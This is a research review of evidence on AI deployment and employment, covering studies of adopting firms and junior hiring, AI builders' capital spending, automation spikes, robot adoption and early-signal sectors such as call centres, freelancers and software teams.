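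Kharazian and colleagues describe adopters as "highly selected", but they don't account for this in some of their conclusions. They advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, although firms that spent little on AI showed no increase in entry-level jobs. In *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, the letter announcing the paper, the title on Kharazian (2026) specifies heavy adopters, but the headline is simply "Companies hire more after AI adoption".

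Ramp and Revelio also have a commercial interest in the paper. Revelio sells the workforce data, Ramp sells the payment services that generate the spending data, and each of the three authors works for one of the two companies. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the results wrong, and the paper reports the weak pre-trends openly.

### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

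In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) use job ads to identify adopters. They searched 198.8 million postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" and found them in 603,152. They then used a language model to pick out 131,845 ads for "integrators", people recruited to build generative AI into a firm's work. A firm with at least one such ad counts as an adopter.

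By this definition, 10,599 of about 285,000 firms had adopted generative AI by March 2025. These adopters were 3.7% of the firms but employed 17.3% of the workers. They averaged 543 employees, compared with 107 at the other firms, and about half of them were in information or professional services.

Junior employment at adopters followed the same path as at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It fell from early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than if it had kept pace with other firms. Senior employment continued to grow. The decline in junior jobs was concentrated in occupations with high exposure scores and came from weaker hiring, not from more people leaving. Adopters hired about five fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison implied. These results resemble the youth gap in ADP's occupation data but come from different records and a different way of grouping workers.

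Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that affects both equally, such as a fall in the firm's sales. Junior employment still fell by about 10% relative to senior employment. They further adjusted for trends that affect juniors and seniors differently within each industry, so a general slump in junior hiring at technology companies cannot explain the result.

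The timing is a problem for the idea that AI caused the fall in junior employment. The main comparison treats a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it posted its first integrator ad in 2025. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted a first ad, so when the fall began, fewer than 500 of the 10,599 firms had posted the ad that identifies them as adopters.

A separate analysis deals with this by tracking junior employment at each firm before and after its first integrator ad. Employment was stable for two years before the ad, began to fall about three quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that the decline is connected with adoption. But the data end in March 2025, so the eight-quarter figure can only come from the small group of unusually early adopters that advertised by early 2023.

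Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do junior work later. In their model, a firm that expects to dismiss a new worker next year hires only if

value of the worker's output this year ≥ wage + hiring cost + discounted cost of dismissal

Suppose the wage is $50,000, recruitment costs $5,000, and dismissal next year would cost $20,000, which the firm values at $19,000 today. If the firm expects to dismiss the worker next year, the worker must produce at least $74,000 to be worth hiring, instead of $55,000. Expecting to automate can therefore reduce hiring before a firm has automated anything.

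If this is right, junior hiring could be a leading indicator of deployment, but a risky one, because it would reflect managers' beliefs about AI, which may be mistaken. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that the decline could be temporary if firms overreacted, and that they cannot test the explanation with their data.

They also found that hiring fell most among juniors from universities in the middle and lower-middle of a five-level quality ranking. Graduates of the most prestigious universities had the most exposed jobs, but hiring of them fell less, so exposure alone does not explain the pattern well. Employers may value those graduates for things AI cannot replace, or the adopters may have become more selective for other reasons.

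### Danish workers and firms' own answers

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked large surveys of workers to records of their jobs and employers, and found no effect of AI adoption on employment, hours or earnings. Young people's employment has declined in Danish occupations exposed to AI, but the decline is unrelated to whether their employers encourage AI use.

Encouragement is a weak measure of deployment because workers can use a chatbot without it, and firms that encourage AI use may not have reorganised anything. If the two groups of firms use similar amounts of AI, comparing them will miss any effect AI has on both. Still, encouragement is less likely than heavy spending to follow directly from a new round of investment, so the Danish comparison may suffer less from selection.

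US firms' survey answers are closer to the Danish result than to either American study. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.3% of firms in the Census survey round from November 2025 to February 2026 said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference. The answers were almost the same two years earlier (2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%). Among the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

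These answers are evidence against large effects at typical adopters, but firms may overlook small ones. A manager who never advertises a junior post may not count it as a job lost to AI. A question about total employment also may not reveal a shift from junior to senior staff.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Kharazian and colleagues | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|---|
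| Sign of adoption | Sustained spending on AI | An ad for an AI integrator | Employer encourages AI use |
| Comparison | Similar spenders that adopt later | Firms without such an ad | Employers that do not encourage it |
| Source of job data | Online profiles | Online profiles | Danish employment records |
| Result for junior or young workers | +12.0% at heavy spenders, no detectable change at light ones | About 8% to 10% lower | Decline unrelated to encouragement |

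The two American studies both take their headcounts and their definition of junior staff from Revelio, so these choices cannot explain why one finds growth and the other decline. The difference more likely comes from which firms they count as adopters and what they compare them with.

The two definitions select very different firms. A small company can pass Ramp's threshold with a few chatbot subscriptions, while a firm that advertises for an integrator intends to change how it works. In the Census survey, just over 1% of AI adopters had hired anyone with AI skills, and 64% had changed nothing about their business to use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison group must therefore include many firms that use AI without advertising for an integrator, which probably makes their estimate too small.

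A firm's size and growth also matter. Ramp's heavy spenders are mostly small companies, many of them in technology, and a company that is still finding customers can use the time AI saves to serve more of them. A large firm with steady demand gains more by leaving junior posts empty. Both studies could therefore be right, because AI could increase junior jobs at the first kind of firm and reduce them at the second.

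Ramp's light spenders offer a small test of this idea because they average 193 employees, closer to the size of the integrator firms. After adoption, the entry-level share of their staff fell by 0.5 percentage points and the share in management and above rose by 0.7, both statistically significant changes. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a shift in the same direction. The entry-level decline amounts to about one junior job at a firm of that size, so it supports the direction of their finding much more than its magnitude.

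Selection can bias the two studies in opposite directions. A firm with new money may buy AI and hire at the same time, which makes AI look good for jobs. A firm under pressure to cut costs may freeze junior hiring and recruit someone to automate its work, which makes AI look bad. Both patterns could appear even if AI had no effect.

Gaps in Revelio's online profiles add errors to both. If staff at technology companies update their profiles sooner, hiring there will show up in the data sooner than equal hiring at a hospital. Revelio reweights its data to make them more representative, but weights based on broad groups cannot fully correct for such differences between individual firms. Employee headcounts also miss freelancers, whom some Ramp customers appear to have replaced with AI.

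Finally, none of these comparisons measures the effect on total employment. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 105 employees, while its rival shrinks to 95. The adopter now employs about 10% more people than its rival, but the two firms still employ 200 people in total.

### What design would settle the question

A randomised experiment would remove the selection problem. A vendor or government agency could offer AI tools and help with installing them to a random half of interested firms, and make the others wait two years. Researchers would then compare junior and senior headcounts in the two groups using tax or payroll records, which don't depend on anyone updating a profile. The comparison should include every firm that was offered the tools, because including only those that accepted would reintroduce the selection problem.

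The experiment would have to be very large. With 1,664 heavy spenders, the margin of error in the Ramp study was more than four percentage points either way. Detecting a 3% effect reliably would take roughly four times as many firms. If the offer persuaded only one extra firm in five to adopt, a 3% effect of adoption would appear as a 0.6% difference between the groups. Detecting that would take about 25 times that number of firms, or more than 160,000. To measure the effect on total employment, researchers would also have to vary the share of firms that receive an offer across local markets and check whether adopters' rivals shrink.

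A much cheaper study could at least show whether the definition of adoption explains the disagreement. Revelio holds both job ads and headcounts, and Kharazian and colleagues have already matched its headcounts to Ramp's spending records. They could identify which of their 21,559 firms advertised for integrators and estimate the change in junior jobs under both definitions. If junior jobs fell at the firms that advertised for integrators and rose at the heavy spenders, the two studies would be describing different kinds of adopter. If junior jobs rose in both groups, the comparison groups or the period would be the more likely explanation.

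The Census Bureau could link firms' survey answers to official employment records. Its survey covers 1.2 million businesses and asks about AI use directly, so it would include the many firms that neither use Ramp nor advertise for AI skills. The linked data would show whether the growth at Ramp's heavy spenders extends beyond small technology companies, though it would not remove selection bias.

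## Capital expenditure by AI builders and by automating firms

Payment records like Ramp's cover what firms spend on using AI, while capital expenditure (capex) figures mix two different signals. When Microsoft builds a data centre, it expects customers to want more AI than they use today. The new capacity raises the limit on how much AI people can use, but doesn't show whose work will change. A supermarket that installs self-service checkouts intends to change how its own shops work, so its spending does show whose work will change, though it has little to do with AI use in general.

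Some companies both build AI and automate their own operations. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, mostly on AI data centres but also on robots and satellites. The total therefore combines spending on building AI with spending on automating warehouses.

### What the builders are spending

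According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the four largest AI builders together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

| | Capex, third quarter 2026 ($bn) | Change in a year | 2026 guidance in January ($bn) | 2026 guidance in October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
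| Microsoft | 45.2 | about +30% | 140 or more | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | +84% | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Microsoft's growth rate is estimated from the total and the other three companies' figures. News reports of the companies' results give the same amounts for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. For Amazon, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of its earnings call, gives $75.9 billion. Fitzgerald's figure is higher because it includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Without finance leases, the total is about $207 billion, so a forecast question with a $210 billion threshold would have to specify whether they count.

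Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's capex, or about 65%, although Fitzgerald puts the share at over 73%. The rest went to Amazon's other businesses.

The October guidance was slightly lower than July's $720–745 billion because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of data-centre capacity from other companies rather than weaker demand. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

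Capex can also fall because builders run short of money. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow in one quarter, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left after capex) fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026). The more builders depend on lenders and shareholders, the more their capex will reflect interest rates and investor confidence as well as expected demand. They could therefore cut capex in 2027 even if AI use is still growing fast.

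### From an order to usable capacity

A builder first signs contracts for chips, buildings and power. It records most of the capex as suppliers deliver, and customers can use the equipment only after the builder installs it and connects it to electricity. Signed commitments are therefore an earlier signal than capex. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations that included leases yet to begin. The total is more than five times its planned capex for 2026. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of the commitments run past 2031. They also cover energy and inventory, so not all of the money will become data-centre capacity.

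The delay between capital spending and use varies greatly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or some 6,200 a day, and that customers take up the capacity almost as fast. By contrast, Meta will start leasing two data-centre projects, in Texas and Louisiana, in 2028 and 2029. It owns 20% of both and has committed to pay $8.2 billion, its share of their expected $41 billion cost. The other $32.8 billion is not part of Meta's capex, so the company's own figures understate what is being built for it.

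Power often limits how much capacity AI builders can add. S&P Global (2026) calls it their main constraint and notes that Microsoft and Amazon now report new capacity in gigawatts instead of servers or chips. Gigawatts in operation probably predict AI use over the next few months better than dollars spent, because chips can't run without electricity and higher chip prices raise capex without adding capacity.

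Capex is also a flow and capacity is a stock, so when capex falls, capacity may still grow, but more slowly. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers every year and each lasts six years, so it always has $60 billion worth. If it doubles its purchases to $20 billion, after a year it has $70 billion worth, only 17% more. If it then cuts purchases to $15 billion, its capacity still grows, because the company retires only $10 billion worth a year.

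### Why the ceiling is loose

Data centres both train new models and serve existing ones to users. Only serving counts as deployment, and capex totals do not show how the builders divide their capacity between the two. In simplified form:

maximum use = capacity × share used for serving × output per unit of capacity

Suppose capacity doubles from 100 to 200 units while the share used for serving falls from 60% to 40%. Serving capacity then rises by a third, from 60 to 80 units. If better software also doubles the output of each unit, maximum use rises by 167%. Capex data alone would reflect the doubling of capacity but not the smaller serving share or the better software.

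The efficiency of AI systems can change quickly. Meta told investors it expects to make its AI system, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it succeeds, the same servers could support roughly ten times as much use. Builders' capex limits how much AI can be used, but forecasters can't calculate that limit from dollars alone.

The ceiling also matters only while demand is above it. In this invented example, use is whichever is smaller, capacity or demand:

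| Year | Capacity | Demand | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 170 | 150 |
| 3 | 225 | 190 | 190 |

Capacity grows by 50% each year. In year 2, use also grows by 50%, so capacity growth predicts it exactly. In year 3, use grows by only 27%, and a forecaster could not have foreseen the slowdown from the builders' spending. Microsoft and Amazon describe an industry that, in late 2026, resembles the first two years. Their executives have to persuade investors to keep funding the spending, so a forecaster should check their accounts against direct measures of use.

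### Cloud revenue, AI revenue and tokens

The builders publish several such measures. The table shows how each changed in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

| | Amazon (AWS) | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | +102% | +114% | about +30% |
| Cloud revenue | +39% | +103% | +48% (Azure) |
| Tokens processed for customers | nearly 17-fold | about 4.6-fold | – |

Microsoft's cloud revenue grew faster than its capex, while Amazon's grew much more slowly than its capex. Amazon expects AWS to grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028, so some of its current spending is for customers it does not yet have. Comparing the builders' capex is therefore a poor way to tell whose customers increased their use the most.

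Cloud revenue is a better measure than capex because outside customers have paid it. But it includes ordinary storage and computing, and the rent that AI developers pay to train models. At Alphabet, Google Cloud's revenue rose to $30.7 billion partly because it sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). These sales bring in revenue whether or not the buyer has started to use the systems. They may account for some of the acceleration in Google Cloud's growth since the second quarter, when it was 82% (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

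Customers' spending on AI itself would be a more direct measure of deployment, but none of the three cloud figures shows it separately. The nearest substitute is spending on Bedrock, the AWS service through which firms use AI models from several developers. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock grew nearly sevenfold in a year. This is good evidence that large companies are deploying more AI, but without the dollar amount we can't tell how much they now use.

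Tokens are the most direct measure of volume. Google's models processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*. A year later, traffic through its API was nearly 32 billion a minute, up 40% from three months earlier, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. If the two figures are comparable, growth averaged about 48% a quarter over the previous three quarters, so it has slowed only slightly.

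Token counts can overstate growth in useful work. An agent that rereads the same long file at every step uses many more tokens than a chatbot that answers once, even if both solve the same problem. Revenue can understate that growth when prices fall. If the 17-fold rise in Bedrock's tokens and the seven-fold rise in spending applied to the same customers, they would be paying about 59% less per token. A forecaster with both figures can at least see whether spending growth comes from more use, higher prices or both.

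Cloud companies' order backlogs are an indicator somewhere between capital expenditure and actual use. AWS has $578 billion of contracted work still to deliver, about three years of revenue at its current rate. Backlog is stronger evidence than a builder's own plans because customers have signed contracts. But if many of those customers are AI developers, their orders are also bets on future demand.

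### Automation spikes at Dutch firms

The most detailed evidence on workers at firms that automate their own work comes from the Netherlands. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) linked firms' automation spending to individual workers' records. Their 2020 working version, which has the same title, gives more detail. It covers 35,567 private non-financial firms from 2000 to 2016, with about 5 million workers a year.

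Statistics Netherlands asks firms what they pay outside specialists for automation services. These payments cover technology such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. They are usually small, averaging 0.44% of a firm's other costs, or about €1,000 per worker.

Bessen and colleagues look for years in which a firm's spending jumps. A firm has an automation spike in a year when

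automation costs that year / average total costs ≥ 3 × (average automation costs in other years / average total costs)

Average total costs are the same on both sides of the rule, so a spike is a year in which a firm spends at least three times its usual amount, adjusted for inflation. A firm that normally spends €50,000 a year has a spike if it spends €150,000 or more. About 29% of the firms had at least one spike, and most of those had only one.

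The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had been at a firm for at least three years before its largest spike with similar workers at firms whose spike came at least five years later. The Ramp study used later adopters as a comparison group in much the same way.

Over five years, the affected workers lost income equal to 9% of one year's pay. In the working version, the loss was 10%, or about €4,000, and the annual loss rose from 1% of a year's pay in the year of the spike to 3% four years later. By then, 12.5% of the workers still at the firm were leaving each year, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. Most of the loss came from time out of work, since daily pay for those with jobs hardly changed. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings.

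In these results, recent hires lost no income on average and older workers lost more, whereas the AI findings from ADP payroll records show a gap among the young. However, Bessen and colleagues follow people who already have jobs, so they would miss a graduate whom a firm never hired.

They repeated the analysis for spikes in computer investment and found no loss of income and no increase in departures. This is a problem for using capex as a signal of displacement, because the automation spending that did predict lost work in this study came from firms' profit-and-loss accounts, which record running costs, whereas the computer figures measure investment in equipment.

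Automation looks much better for jobs at the level of the firm. Bessen, Goos and colleagues found in *Firm-Level Automation* that employment and revenue grew faster at firms with an automation spike than at firms without one. In the working-paper version of the study of workers, the difference in employment growth was about two percentage points a year. Employment growth slowed markedly around the spike, however. Comparing automating firms with all others would therefore suggest that automation creates jobs, while comparing the same firms before and after a spike would suggest the opposite. Neither comparison proves cause, but both patterns make sense if successful firms are the ones that can afford to automate.

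### The French dispute over what counts as automation

Two research teams have reached opposite conclusions from the same French data. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) covers 57,110 manufacturers between 1994 and 2013, of which 859 imported industrial robots. After a firm first imported robots, its employment was about 11% higher than a simple comparison with other firms would predict. But the importers had already been growing faster than other firms for five years, and their lead shrank after the robots arrived.

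To separate the effect of robots from that of growing sales, Bonfiglioli and colleagues used each firm's early characteristics to calculate its exposure to robots. Their measure multiplies the robot intensity of the firm's industry by the share of its workers in jobs that robots can do, such as welding and painting. Employment fell more at exposed firms. The estimates imply that robot exposure would lower annual employment growth at a typical maker of car parts by 0.3 percentage points relative to a typical winemaker.

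Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that automation increased employment, but they counted investment in any industrial equipment as automation. Bonfiglioli and colleagues argue that this broad definition explains the disagreement with other studies, because most equipment helps workers instead of replacing them. For example, a bakery may need another baker if it buys an oven, but not if it buys a robot to pack the bread.

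Their own test only partly supports this explanation. When they widened their definition to include other machines for lifting, loading and welding, the effect on employment was no longer statistically significant, but it did not become positive. The two studies also use different statistical methods, which could explain some of the gap.

The negative result has weaknesses too. It barely changes when Bonfiglioli and colleagues leave out every firm that imported robots. They find this reassuring because firms can also buy robots from French suppliers, but the result would also hold steady if the measure reflected some other problem for factories with many welders and painters, such as foreign competition. The effect on employment is not significant with a different source of robot data, which divides manufacturing into only 13 sectors.

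Total investment in equipment is therefore a poor indicator of displacement, even in manufacturing. Investment in a narrow category, such as robots, is more informative, provided that the comparison accounts for the growth that led the firm to buy them.

### Why generative AI rarely appears as capex

Most firms that use generative AI buy no hardware to run it. An insurer that pays $30 a month for each of 1,000 employees to use a chatbot spends $360,000 a year, all of it a running cost. If it connects a model to its claims system and pays by the token, those fees are also a running cost. The capital is in a cloud company's data centre, which may be in another country and serve thousands of other customers. The insurer could stop replacing claims clerks who leave without any change in its reported investment.

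Automating firms sometimes make capital investments in AI themselves. A bank may buy its own chips to run an open-weight model, and accounting rules often allow firms to treat the cost of developing their own software as an investment. But usually the AI builders' capex rises in the technology industry while any effect on jobs appears in insurance, law or retail, and capex figures can't be used to connect the two.

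The Dutch measure would do somewhat better because it covers running costs. It should count a payment to a specialist who installs an AI customer service system, although a chatbot subscription might be recorded under software or office expenses. The definition of a spike still suits a warehouse system better than a subscription. A firm that increases its spending by half every year for four years ends up spending five times as much as it did at the start, but it never has a spike because its final year is only about 2.5 times the average of the other years. AI spending could easily follow that path if a firm adds users gradually.

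A survey that asked firms to report AI fees separately, along with any payments to integrators, would solve much of this problem. Until statistical agencies collect such data, payment records are the closest substitute.

### How long investment takes to raise productivity

Even when firms invest, productivity gains can be slow to appear, as they were with personal computers. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a study by Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, of how investment in computers and communications equipment affected productivity across US industries. Productivity was slightly lower for the first four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in the twelfth, at about 0.6 percentage points.

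If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the launch of the personal computer in 1981, gains from AI would appear around 2030 and peak around 2034. This estimate relies on one historical case, and the starting dates are debatable. AI could spread faster because users rent the hardware and already have computers, or because it is improving much faster than computers did.

Peng attributes the delay to late spending on reorganising work, an explanation more useful to a forecaster than the dates. Each dollar of computer hardware required at least $1.70 of other spending, on software, data systems and reorganisation, and spending on reorganisation did not take off until the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most were those that invested most in redesigning their work, not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

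For AI, a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of such complementary spending in 2026. Applying the old ratio to the four builders' planned capex would give more than $1.2 trillion. The comparison is very rough because the survey covers the United States, while the builders serve the whole world and are equipping data centres for years of expected demand. The ratio also comes from computers that industries bought mostly for their own use. Still, Goldman Sachs also finds that reorganisation lags further behind hardware than it did in the 1990s. If that is right, complementary spending by ordinary firms would be a better early sign of productivity gains than further record capex by the builders.

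### Nordhaus's tests

Capital data can also bear on a much larger question, whether AI will cause economic growth to accelerate without an obvious limit. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Growth is roughly

capital's share of income × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour + productivity growth

If capital grows by 5% a year while labour and productivity stay constant, the economy grows by 2% when capital's share of income is 40% and by 4% when it is 80%. Faster growth leaves more to invest, so capital can then grow faster too. This happens only if firms can easily replace workers with computers and other information capital. If they can't, the remaining human work becomes a bottleneck, and ever cheaper computing adds less and less to growth.

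Nordhaus therefore tested whether US data were moving as the theory predicts. Among other things, he checked whether productivity growth was speeding up, whether capital was growing faster relative to output, and whether capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital were rising. Most of the tests failed. The two shares were moving in the predicted direction, but too slowly to suggest that such an acceleration was near.

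His data end before the current building boom, so the tests are worth repeating, though some would be more informative than others. Hundreds of billions of dollars of new servers will raise information technology's share of capital even if the servers sit idle, so the economy could now pass that test on firms' expectations alone. Productivity growth is much harder to raise without real use, so a sustained acceleration would be stronger evidence that firms had put the new capital to work.

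## Early-automating work: call centres, freelancers, software teams and AI developers

Nordhaus's tests rely on economy-wide productivity growth, which takes years to respond to a new technology. A forecaster who wants an earlier sign could watch a few kinds of firm where AI fits the work and staffing changes quickly, much as public health agencies track flu through a small number of "sentinel" clinics.

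Call centres, freelance platforms, software teams and AI developers are the obvious places to look for early signs of AI deployment. So far they have been more useful for showing how automation proceeds inside a firm than for early warning of job losses.

### What makes a good sentinel

A good sentinel does work that AI can already do and that people can check easily, as programmers check code by running it. Labour should be a large part of its costs, so that managers have a reason to automate. Its staffing must also be able to change quickly, which is easiest where many people leave every year and managers can choose not to replace them.

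These qualities also make sentinels unrepresentative. Most jobs include a lot of work that is hard to check or hand over, so a fall of a fifth in call-centre employment would not imply a similar fall among nurses or site managers, even years later. Sentinels also have shocks of their own: outsourced work moves between countries, technology companies over-hired during the pandemic, and AI developers spend investors' money. A sentinel gives early warning only if other work later follows it, and there has not yet been enough evidence, from one short episode, to show how often that happens or how long it takes.

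### Call centres

Global call-centre headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). Each of the latest eight quarter-end figures was lower than a year earlier, the only such falls among the 70 figures since 2009. The most recent fall was the steepest. The decline started in high-income countries.

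In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount used to move in line with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT's release, it stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing. This is the best evidence that AI played a part, because a general hiring slowdown would not explain the difference. Customers' move from phone calls to apps and web forms could explain some of it.

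Going by the count of quarters, the first year-on-year fall came in the third quarter of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT came out. The decline among young US workers in exposed occupations became statistically significant in payroll records the same year, so the fall was not an especially early warning.

Job growth in the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call-centre work, seems to contradict the global figures. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, or nearly 4%, and now employ 1.68 million. Both sets of figures could be right, because the Philippine total comes from the industry and includes back-office work, while Revelio counts call-centre roles in online profiles. Work may also be moving to the Philippines from more expensive countries.

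AI may be helping call-centre work move abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. If software can translate a call, a company in Texas has less reason to pay for agents in Texas. Heavier use of AI would then raise headcount in Manila and lower it in the United States, so a forecaster who watched only one country could get the direction wrong.

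The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance raised the number of customer problems that support staff resolved per hour by 15%. If every Philippine agent had made that gain in 2025, the same workload would have needed 13% fewer people, and employment could have grown by 3.7% only if the workload had grown by about 19%. Either the workload grew roughly that much or most agents gained much less than 15%. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that the industry's revenue is still rising while its employment growth slows, which is consistent with modest productivity gains.

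The industry has also lowered its targets. The wider outsourcing sector has about 1.9 million workers and would have had to grow by 9.6% a year to reach its original goal of 2.5 million by 2028. The new best case of 2.14 million requires growth of about 4% a year, close to the 2025 rate. The Straits Times interprets the lower targets partly as a correction of ambitious expectations.

Proposed US restrictions on offshore call centres could soon make the Philippine figures even harder to interpret. A bipartisan bill in Congress and proposals from the US communications regulator would discourage companies from sending calls abroad. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) describes how the Philippines and India are preparing to resist. Clients may postpone expansion before any rule takes effect, so if Philippine hiring weakens in 2027, AI will be only one possible cause.

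Large outsourcing companies report their headcounts to shareholders, but changes in those figures don't necessarily reflect changes in total employment. TP, the largest, grew from about 410,000 employees at the end of 2022 to about 500,000 a year later, mostly because it bought a rival, Majorel, with about 80,000 staff. TaskUs, a smaller company, grew from about 48,000 to 59,000 during 2024. An outsourcer can also gain staff because a client has closed its own call centre.

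Outsourcers' cost plans are an earlier indicator of AI deployment than their headcounts. Revelio Labs reports that TP aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, which is under 2% of TP's revenue of roughly €10 billion. The chief executive of TaskUs has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, but this is a prediction from someone who sells the service.

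Much of the decline would not show up in broader employment data. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of call-centre workers who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move to technical support, customer success or software and data roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

### Freelancers

A client can stop using a freelancer without notice or severance pay, so spending on freelance platforms should change in response to AI sooner than payrolls do. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, looked for this in payment records from Ramp, where Stevens works. The sample covers firms that bought work through platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the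 share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

To estimate how far AI replaced freelancers, Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by how heavily they relied on freelancers before ChatGPT. In the most reliant group, freelancers' share of spending fell by 15 percentage points relative to the least reliant group, while the AI companies' share rose by 0.8 points. Stevens concludes that these firms spent three cents more on AI for every dollar less on freelancers. The figure for the next most reliant group was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

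The three-cent figure is less precise than it looks. Dividing the 0.8-point rise by the 15-point fall gives about five cents, and the 20- to 25-fold saving that Stevens also reports implies four or five cents.

More importantly, the ratio does not measure the price of replacing a freelancer. A firm that spends less on Upwork may have moved the money to a new employee or to AI from Google or Microsoft, which the study does not count. It may also have cut the spending because the project ended.

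Some of the fall would probably have happened without AI. A firm's group depends on its freelance spending in the second quarter of 2022 alone. A start-up that paid freelancers to build its website that spring would be in the most reliant group, and its freelance spending would drop once the website was finished. Stevens acknowledges that the most reliant firms' freelance share had been significantly higher in late 2021, so it was already falling before ChatGPT.

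The Remote Labor Index, the benchmark built from freelance projects, gives another reason for doubt. In late 2025 the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of its projects to a professional standard, yet by then the freelance share of these firms' spending had fallen by almost four fifths. AI agents cannot have been doing most of the work freelancers had lost unaided. Some of that work was probably shorter and easier than the benchmark's projects, and some clients may have done the work themselves with a chatbot's help.

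Research that compares different kinds of freelance work is more persuasive. Stevens cites one study in which demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning and chatbot development held steady or grew. A general slump in freelancing would not produce that difference, so a forecaster should track the gap between these kinds of work. Total platform spending in the Ramp sample did not start to fall until about the third quarter of 2024, no earlier than call-centre headcount.

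### Software teams

Software developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so their records best show what happens after a team starts using AI heavily. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

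How much of the increase AI caused is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. By this method, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Only about 12% came when developers first used AI, and the rest built up as they used it more. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI give an average gain of 14% to 18%, which is not significant at the 5% level. These estimates may be too low, because they treat the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI.

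The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number per developer roughly doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. These figures do not suggest that the company needed fewer developers. The gain from AI was largest among managers, some of whom had written little code before.

Spending on AI grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. An estimate of output based on growth in the bill would have been about 12 times too high.

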